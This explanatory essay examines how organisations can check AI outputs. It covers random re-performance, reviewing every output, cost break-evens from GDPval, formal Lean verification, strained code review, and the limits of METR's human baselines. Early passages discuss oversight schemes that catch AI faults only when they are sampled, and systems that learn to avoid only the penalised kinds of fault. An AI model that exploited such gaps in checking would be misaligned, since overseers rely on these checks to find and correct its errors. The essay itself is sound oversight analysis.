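|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 184 |
| 3% | 42 | about 650 |
| 0.001% | 125,000 | about 2 million |

At 3%, only about 16 of the 650 examples lead to a penalty, and the AI gains from the rest without punishment. If the fault occurs on one claim in 1,000, the insurer would need more than five years to collect 650 examples. It would take less time with more claims and longer with a rarer fault.

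Saunders replies that a sufficiently intelligent system could calculate the expected penalty without experiencing one. The commenter answers that such systems acquire their goals through training, so training has to include the penalty somehow. Saunders also suggests showing the system artificial examples of the fault with the penalty attached. But the system might then learn to avoid only the kinds of fault in the examples, which would be little help against faults nobody has thought of.

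A good prediction of the result reduces the noise that sampling adds. In Wang's method, the added variance is (1/s − 1)(Y − g)², where s is the sampling rate, Y is the result and g is the predicted result. For the wrongly refused claim (Y = 0), with 5% sampling and a predicted 0.9 chance of a correct decision, this is 19 × 0.9² = 15.4. If the model had predicted 0.1, the variance would be only 0.19. The hardest faults to train away are therefore those that the predicting model also rates as likely to be correct.

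### Copying human mistakes

A system that learns to predict assessors' decisions will copy a mistake that most of them share. But if they only make occasional careless errors on different claims, their most common answer is still right, and a system that learns to give that answer can outperform any one of them.

Christiano replies that the sampled person can think for much longer than anyone could about every decision. The system then learns to predict the result of careful deliberation, which it can supply in seconds. He suggests that a group could even take the person's place. In the 450 hours that 300 ordinary reproductions take, the insurer could instead have an assessor, a plumber and a lawyer each spend five hours on each of 30 claims. The AI would get better answers to learn from, but only a tenth as many.

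The insurer can test whether this works. Christiano proposes recording the circumstances of past decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and comparing how well the AI and a person deciding at normal speed predict the outcome of that deliberation. If the AI predicts it better, the case for having people make these decisions becomes much weaker.

Extra time helps people avoid mistakes caused by haste more than mistakes caused by lack of knowledge. If a panel cannot tell after 15 hours whether a refusal was right, the AI can learn only the panel's guess. Amplification, in which AI assistants answer parts of the question for the person, is meant to extend what people can judge.

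### Keeping the reproducers in practice

People whom the system rarely consults may forget how to do the task, which would make their answers worse training data. Christiano considers this a weak constraint because people can work regularly even if each machine is rarely checked. One person could oversee thousands of machines and carefully examine a few decisions a day.

The insurer's 300 reproductions would keep about three people busy full time. Redoing every claim would take 94 people, and if the insurer divided the 300 among that many, each would decide only about three claims a month. Giving the work to three people keeps them in practice, but it also makes the AI depend more on their habits. The insurer could rotate people through the job for several months at a time and have a second person redo some of their claims.

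### Harms that cannot be repaired

The person's answer may come after the AI has acted, in which case it can improve later decisions but can't prevent the harm from this one. A home insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can reopen it and pay with interest, but a health insurer that wrongly refuses urgent surgery may be unable to repair the harm.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines the situations in which learning from mistakes is enough. No small number of decisions may matter much, and the developers must be able to collect data and retrain the system before its errors add up to something irreversible. Under these conditions, he aims for a total loss, compared with a system that pursues the right goals, that grows no faster than in proportion to:

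largest possible harm from one decision × number of decisions before retraining takes effect × √(total number of decisions)

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks, halving when the number of decisions quadruples. Retraining twice as often also halves the bound. But the bound is useful only if the harm the system could do before retraining is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple (convex) learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but offers no proof.

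Checkers must be competent even when the stakes are small. Christiano accepts that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the AI is doing. The insurer can reopen any wrongly refused claim, but it could still lose a great deal of money if its reproducers never recognised the errors.

For harms that cannot be undone, the system could ask a person before it acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. It keeps several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that an assessor would pay a claim, and another gives 60%. The imitator pays with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10%, and asks the assessor in the remaining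 30% of cases. As it learns, the models agree more and it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely enough with the person always in charge, its probability with the imitator stays below a calculable limit. Unlike earlier results, theirs does not require the world to reset after a mistake. They also simulated an imitator that learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. It asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 time steps, most of which required no recommendation, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

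The guarantee holds only if the possibilities the imitator considers include the person's actual way of deciding. It also doesn't protect against harms the person would have caused anyway. The person has to answer before the system acts, so the health insurer would lose some of the speed that made sampling attractive. The insurer could still combine the two methods. Its AI would ask about surgery requests it is unsure about before deciding them, and doctors would redo a random sample of the rest to look for errors the AI was confident about.

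## Weighing the costs of generating, checking and redoing work

An organisation that uses an AI system may pay to produce an output, to check it, and to redo it. AI has made producing an output much cheaper, but an assessor who redoes an insurance claim assessment still needs the 90 minutes it took before the insurer bought the system. Re-performance therefore costs as much as the work did before AI, and most organisations can afford it only for a sample of outputs.

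| The insurer's options for 10,000 claims a month | Cost | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a random 300 | $36,000 | An estimate of the error rate, and corrections within those 300 |
| Review every claim | $200,000 | Corrections of the errors that a reviewer notices |
| Reproduce every claim | $1,200,000 | A second, independent decision on every claim |

Only the cost of the sample stays the same as the number of claims grows. But the sample leaves most errors uncorrected, so the insurer also needs to know when having a person look at every output is worth the cost.

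### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured all three costs for professional work. This OpenAI benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished result for each, such as a legal brief or a care plan.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's result with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the results depend partly on who did the grading. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

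The table shows average costs per task. The figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 produces a result | 4.5 minutes | $0.76 |
| An expert assesses the result | 109 minutes | $86 |
| An expert does the task | 404 minutes | $361 |

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but notes that this excludes human oversight. To include it, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who assesses the AI's result, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task by hand:

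expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human's time

Here *w* is the AI's win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its result to the professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone, whereas counting only the AI's 4.5 minutes would suggest a 90-fold speedup. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would need about 464 minutes, so working alone would be faster.

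The tasks behind these averages vary widely in length. One task in the full set takes an estimated 605 hours, and redoing work of that length is expensive, as METR's human baselines for software tasks also show. The models' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the models did worst on the tasks that took people longest to redo.

### The break-even point

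The AI saves time only if the expected time is shorter than the human's time alone. Rearranging the formula gives the success rate it needs:

w > (model's time + review time) / human's time

With GDPval's averages and GPT-5, this figure is about 28%. For the insurer, whose AI takes almost no time, it depends on how long a proper review takes.

| Review time per claim | Success rate needed to save time |
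|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17%, or one in six |
| 45 minutes | 50% |
| 80 minutes | 89%, or about nine in ten |
| 90 minutes | No success rate is high enough |

The insurer's AI is right on 95% of claims, so it saves time in the first three cases, but the savings vary widely. With 15-minute reviews, a claim takes an average of 19.5 minutes of human time (15 + 0.05 × 90). With 80-minute reviews, it takes 84.5 minutes, which saves only 6%. Checking everything can never save time when a check takes as long as the work, as re-performance does.

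The win rates in the paper date from 2025, and newer models do much better. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* by the same team puts the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the latter score as a record in April. Both figures count ties as successes, so they are not comparable with GPT-5's 39%, but counting ties makes sense here because a result as good as a professional's rarely needs redoing. The launch page for a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score, so the best current models may do better still.

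If an AI system succeeds on 84.9% of tasks and takes as long as GPT-5, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, and the expert is 2.3 times as fast as when working alone. Review takes 62% of that time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. If each review still took 109 minutes, even a model that never failed and answered instantly would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast (404/109). Saving more time than that would require shorter or fewer reviews.

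An expert could also ask the AI to try again before doing the task by hand. By the paper's formula, unlimited attempts would cut GPT-5's average to 291 minutes but leave the break-even success rate unchanged. This assumes that the model is as likely to succeed at a task it has just failed as at any other. In practice, a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, although Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the expert can improve the instructions and will review later attempts faster.

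### The cost of missed errors

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When they had experts look again at the results on which GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so the formula overstates how often an expert would need to redo the work, but it treats a dangerous mistake the same as a merely subpar result.

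The insurer can add the cost of missed errors itself. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, reviewers notice 60% of its errors, and reproducers notice all the errors in the claims they redo. If *L* is the average loss from an uncorrected error, the cost per claim is:

reviewing everything: $20 + 0.05 × 0.6 × $120 + 0.05 × 0.4 × L = $23.60 + 0.02L

reproducing 3%: 0.03 × $120 + 0.05 × 0.97 × L = $3.60 + 0.0485L

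Reviewing every claim is cheaper than sampling if an uncorrected error costs more than about $700. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, that threshold rises to about $5,900, because reviewers check just as many claims but find a tenth as many errors. Improving the AI therefore strengthens the financial case for sampling, even though sampling still leaves 97% of the remaining errors uncorrected. The loss from a wrongly refused operation may be far above either threshold.

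### Is checking easier than doing?

Everything so far depends on how long a proper check takes compared with the work itself. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, argues that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Wei's announcement of the essay, which OKX reposted, adds the example of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are easy to confirm but might take a search of 100 websites to find. The announcement also gives counterexamples, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as long as calculating it.

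The insurer's question of when a leak began can work like a BrowseComp question. If the AI gives a date and the page of the plumber's report it comes from, an assessor can confirm in a minute that the date is there. But the assessor would have to read the rest of the file to rule out a later letter that corrects it.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks such problems are common, and argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most everyday products have flaws that close research would reveal and that buyers would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws because they don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

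A mathematical result also suggests that checking isn't always easier than doing the work. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. However, a customer doesn't need a general procedure, because they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one.

That reply is weaker when something that looks simple can contain a hidden flaw. Suppose an AI system writes the insurer's payment software. A single security hole can let a thief in, so to rule out holes, a reviewer has to consider every line and every way the lines interact. But if someone claims to have found a hole, the insurer can test the claim by trying the attack on a copy of the system. Confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none, which is one reason to hope that debate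 can reduce the work of checking.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that checking analytical work amounts to redoing it. They give the example of a police officer, who can weigh a risk score from a purpose-built program against other things they know about the case. But when a general-purpose AI system writes the whole analysis, the officer can identify an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out independently. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full time savings of automation and meaningful human oversight of the same work.

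Summarising a long witness statement is a good test of their argument. An officer can quickly compare each sentence of the AI's summary with the statement, which will expose invented or distorted facts. The officer has to read the whole statement to find out what the summary omits, and could then write a summary in a few more minutes. The insurer's 80-minute review is similar, because an assessor spends most of their 90 minutes reading the file.

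The argument is too strong as a general rule, though. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to assess work that took 404 minutes to do, and much of that work was analytical. But they had a professional's finished result to compare with the AI's. An ordinary reviewer would not, and may need more than 109 minutes to find the AI's errors.

The time a check takes depends partly on the evidence that comes with the answer. Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is the product of two primes. Without help, a checker has to search for the factors. If the person also supplies them, 89 and 97, the checker only needs to multiply them and confirm that both are prime. With primes hundreds of digits long, the search could take longer than anyone can wait, but a computer could still check the supplied factors almost at once.

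The insurer can use this by requiring its AI to give a page number for every fact it relies on, which makes invented facts easy to catch. Checking for omissions still takes a lot of work, because page numbers can't show that nothing else in the file matters.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The checks that take people the least work are those a computer can do completely. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long. At one 50-line page a minute, reading it would take about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

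Nobody needs to read Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, let alone redo it, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check does not depend on how large or difficult the search for the proof was. A mistake by Claude could have made the proof fail the check, but could not have made a false formal statement pass.

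A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish a researcher's claim, the formal statement of it given to the computer, and the computer's verdict. Lean establishes that the verdict is right about the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the claim.

For the Riemann hypothesis, that comparison is manageable. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. A mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement defines the function correctly, excludes only those zeros and adds no extra assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether the proof assumes anything beyond the standard ones. The statement and the definitions behind it are a tiny fraction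 of the 17 million lines, and many mathematicians know what they should contain.

Other results are easier to mistranslate. Eigner and colleagues cite Bastounis and colleagues, who examined a Lean version of a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the Lean version used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. In another example, reading "odd" as "prime" produced a different theorem, which Lean also accepted. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful.

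A small experiment by Eigner and colleagues shows that a person may still have to clarify what a claim means after software has checked it. They gave an AI agent the claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Lean took 19 seconds to check this claim and one other, proving that the maximum is not exactly 0.37 but does round to it. The claim is therefore true only if the author meant a rounded value, which only the author can confirm.

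Most AI work doesn't come with a check like this. Eigner and colleagues report that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and that only about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. An insurance claim has no formal version, because no set of axioms determines whether a plumber's letter is credible.

### Signs that checking is becoming the bottleneck

If work takes less effort to produce but not to check, unchecked work should pile up or go through with less scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212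 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
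| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds, because there were so many more pull requests. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work and to have approved whatever exceeded it without comment.

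The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that such measures don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet or code that has become harder to maintain. To find out whether its reviewers were missing more problems, a company could ask experienced engineers to examine or redo a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed.

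Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The $856 works out to roughly $20 per pull request, about what the insurer pays for a 15-minute review.

The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review, while the rate for pull requests with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. But among what the researchers call "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

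Developers also use AI to help them review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The interviews suggest that the growing volume of reviews may have pushed developers towards these tools. The tools may save time, but a reviewer who relies on an AI summary can miss whatever it leaves out.

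Scientists report a similar imbalance. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These figures are self-reported, but a growing backlog is plausible because an AI system can propose an experiment in seconds that may still take months to run. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

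Eigner and colleagues propose a framework meant to direct scarce human attention to where it is needed. Software checks each result, and a person makes decisions at only four points: stating the claims, reviewing how the AI interpreted them, dealing with any mismatches, and accepting or rejecting the verdicts. But the researchers tested only the software stage, on two short claims, and have not measured how much human time the framework saves or adds. A laboratory that adopted it would not know in advance whether its reviews would be closer in length to the insurer's 15-minute reviews or its 80-minute ones.

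## Recognising work that people cannot reproduce

An assessor can redo one of the insurer's claims because the file still exists, reading it takes 90 minutes, and the claimant loses nothing when the claim is redone. Organisations also give AI systems work that does not meet all three of these conditions. The table gives a test for each of the main obstacles to redoing work.

| Obstacle | Test | Can time or money remove it? |
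|---|---|---|
| The situation has changed | Could someone start today from the position the AI started from? | No |
| Nobody can hand over the context | Could a competent outsider do the task from the written record alone? | Only if someone records the context in advance |
| Redoing the work would cause harm or breach privacy | Would the law and the people affected allow a second attempt? | No |
| The work takes too long | Would the result arrive in time to change a decision, at a price worth paying? | Yes, up to a point |
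| No available person can do it | Can any candidate reliably solve similar tasks with known answers? | Sometimes, by hiring or training |

A larger budget doesn't help people reproduce work when the situation has changed, or when repeating the work would cause harm or violate privacy. It also doesn't help when the necessary context has been lost or nobody is able to do the task. More time and money can help when the work is long, or when the missing context or ability can still be found.

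### Lost situations, missing context and harm

Suppose the insurer's AI negotiates a repair price of $9,000 with a builder. An assessor can't repeat the negotiation to check it, because the builder now knows that the insurer will pay $9,000. A person can't repeat an AI's share sale from last Tuesday either, because that day's prices are no longer available and the sale itself may have moved them.

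An assessor can still redo a single decision from the record. The insurer could show the assessor the first two messages and ask what to offer next. If the AI offered $8,000 and the assessor would have offered $7,000, no one can find out whether the lower offer would have saved $1,000 or ended the talks. The insurer would learn more by having people conduct a random share of new negotiations and comparing their average prices with the AI's. This would show whether people or the AI negotiate better overall, but not which of the AI's past negotiations went badly.

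Missing context is harder to recognise than other obstacles, because the reproducer may not know that anything is missing. An AI system that has handled a builder's invoices for two years may have good reason to question one that looks normal to an outsider. If the reproducer approves it, they disagree because they knew different things, and neither has necessarily made an error. The insurer can prevent this with little effort by logging everything the AI draws on, but it can't recover a phone call that nobody recorded.

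Some work is easy to repeat but shouldn't be. A doctor can reread a scan, but shouldn't take a second biopsy just to check whether an AI system chose the right spot. Someone who confided in a counselling chatbot may not want an employee to read the conversation. The company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the error rate in their conversations may not apply to the rest.

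### How length defeats sampling

The insurer spends 450 hours a month redoing a sample of 300 claims. The next table shows what it could achieve in the same time if each task took longer to redo. The table uses the earlier formula for a sample with no errors and the same rate of $80 an hour.

| Time to redo one task | Tasks redone in 450 hours | 95% upper limit on the error rate if all are correct | Cost of a 1% limit |
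|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 300 | 1% | $36,000 |
| 32 hours | 14 | 19% | $768,000 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 2 | 78% | $3,840,000 |

Sampling lets people check a growing number of outputs, but it can't make each reproduction faster. Long projects also tend to be few. An engineering firm whose AI completes ten month-long designs a year could redo all ten, find every one correct, and still conclude only that the process probably goes wrong less than 26% of the time.

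### METR's human baselines

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced these costs when it timed people on the tasks it gives to AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI progress by the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI.

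The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

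The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, an AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Because a program scores the AI's work, METR needs only people's times, not their answers. But they do the same work as a reproducer, since each person independently attempts the AI's task from the same materials.

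The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. In the two task sets with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. In a later note for METR, one of the study's main authors explains that METR left the failures out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. David Rein, a co-author, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that a failure by a competent person is still evidence of difficulty, but that METR would need more attempts per task to use it.

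### Why the longest tasks have no human times

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Rein gives the example of a task that he thinks nobody completed for METR, which is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files.

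Having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours (2 × 50 × 32). A METR researcher estimated that this would easily cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. Such tasks are also hard to design. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay that urged METR to add longer tasks, METR's existing, incomplete human times took several researcher-years of work.

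Meanwhile, AI systems were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed too few of the long tasks for METR to locate its limit. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

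Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in those horizons, which is METR's main interest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that noise in the human times may have made the best models' horizons look too long, rather than too short. It suggested a correction of about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

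METR can tolerate such errors because it is measuring a trend over tasks that range from seconds to many hours. Its estimates of that trend could still be wrong if the guesses for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, as the METR author acknowledges in their note. An organisation that wants to know whether a particular 32-hour piece of work is correct has a harder problem, because estimating how long a person would have taken doesn't help it check the answer.

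According to the same note, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure the length of task that an AI system completes 99% of the time. Faults such as unfair scoring would have to affect far fewer than 1% of those tasks. If each task took 32 hours, one human attempt at each of the 300 tasks would take 9,600 hours in total.

### What METR uses instead

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's view in November 2026 that the capabilities important for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR still uses the time horizon but relies less on timing people. Its new task set includes much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for these tasks are estimates. On this scale, models such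 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

METR has also added tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although Faisal reports that they rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Such expert review takes far less time than having each researcher design a rival evaluation. It works here because the judges are also the intended users. Judging whether a bridge design is safe would require more than a sense of whether it looks useful.

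Another method compares AI systems with each other instead of with unaided people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had up to eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The researchers could measure how fast each program ran, so they didn't need to know the best possible solution. The result measures how much better one model is than the other, but not how often either is wrong.

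For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to confidential evidence of how far AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR told readers which conclusions depended on redacted material and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis and have to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders trust an auditor who has seen a company's books.

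Other ideas include training AI systems to estimate how long a task would take a person, and collecting data from ordinary work. The AI systems need some measured human times to learn from, and if these cover mainly short tasks, the estimates may not hold for long ones.

### Tasks that people can reproduce may be unusually easy for AI

METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so that they are fair to both people and AI. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project well could do. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

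Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam tried to quantify this difference using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that AI systems complete real tasks 80% of the time only when the tasks take people no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The calculation compares different collections of tasks, so the exact ratios may not mean much, but the direction of the difference agrees with METR's own findings.

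An organisation can make the same mistake by redoing only the work that is easy to redo. If the insurer reproduces its written claims and skips those that depended on phone calls, even a perfect result doesn't show how the AI handles the phone claims. The insurer should report the share of its work that it couldn't reproduce alongside the error rate.

### When nobody can do the task well enough

Some people will do badly on test cases because the work is unfamiliar to them, as the professionals in CoworkerBench did, and specialists might do better. Other tasks have no specialists. For example, no person could redo the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, although the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it by computer.

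If reproducers' errors are independent of the AI's, the earlier formula shows that the disagreement rate becomes less sensitive to the AI's error rate as reproducers get worse. If a reproducer errs on 5% of claims, a rise of ten percentage points in the AI's error rate raises the disagreement rate by nine points. If the reproducer errs on 40%, the same rise adds only two points. If the reproducer is wrong half the time, the two disagree on half of all claims, whatever the AI's error rate. The comparison becomes useless in practice long before that. For an AI that errs on 1% of claims and a reproducer who errs on 40%, a sample of 300 claims would estimate the AI's error rate with a margin of ±28 percentage points.

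Long tasks make this worse, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to calculate the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The calculation may underestimate people, since some of their failures had nothing to do with ability. But it suggests that AI systems may overtake the people available to reproduce their work sooner than METR's 50% horizon implies.

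People's results can still be useful for ranking. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The study found that Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. To match a result that took the best expert 23 hours of computing, the model would have needed about ten.

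That is strong evidence that the model chose experiments better than these experts did. It doesn't show that its choices were the best possible, or that each of its conclusions was correct. A laboratory could use such a comparison to decide who should plan its experiments, but would need another method, such as repeating the key experiment, to check a particular conclusion.

### Delay

A larger team can redo a sample of tasks sooner, but not always a single task. Ten engineers can redo ten 32-hour tasks in four working days by taking one each. They can't redo a six-month project in 18 days if each step depends on the one before.

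By the time people finish reproducing an AI system's work, the organisation may have replaced the system. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to 12 in Cotra's figures. An organisation that spent three months reproducing the older model's work would have measured the error rate of a system it might no longer use. Tests can also become outdated while they are being built. A METR researcher commented below the "bigger boat" essay that AI systems had partly mastered a new set of long tasks, made with the research group Epoch AI, while the set was still in development.

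An organisation can reuse human results to check later versions of an AI system if it stores the starting materials as well as the answers. It can then run each new version on the same tasks and compare the results without paying anyone to redo the work. It has to keep the answers private, because a model that has seen them in training may repeat them without being able to solve similar tasks. It should also replace some of the tasks each year, because they become less representative as the organisation's work changes.

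Reproducing the work doesn't help when someone needs to act on the output before the reproduction is finished. If a mistake could do irreparable harm, the organisation must either wait or use a faster check.

### Losing the people who could do the work

People who rely on AI may become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648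 patients afterwards.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so another change at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have found fewer growths. The result is a good reason to test people's unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't prove that the tool reduced the doctors' skill.

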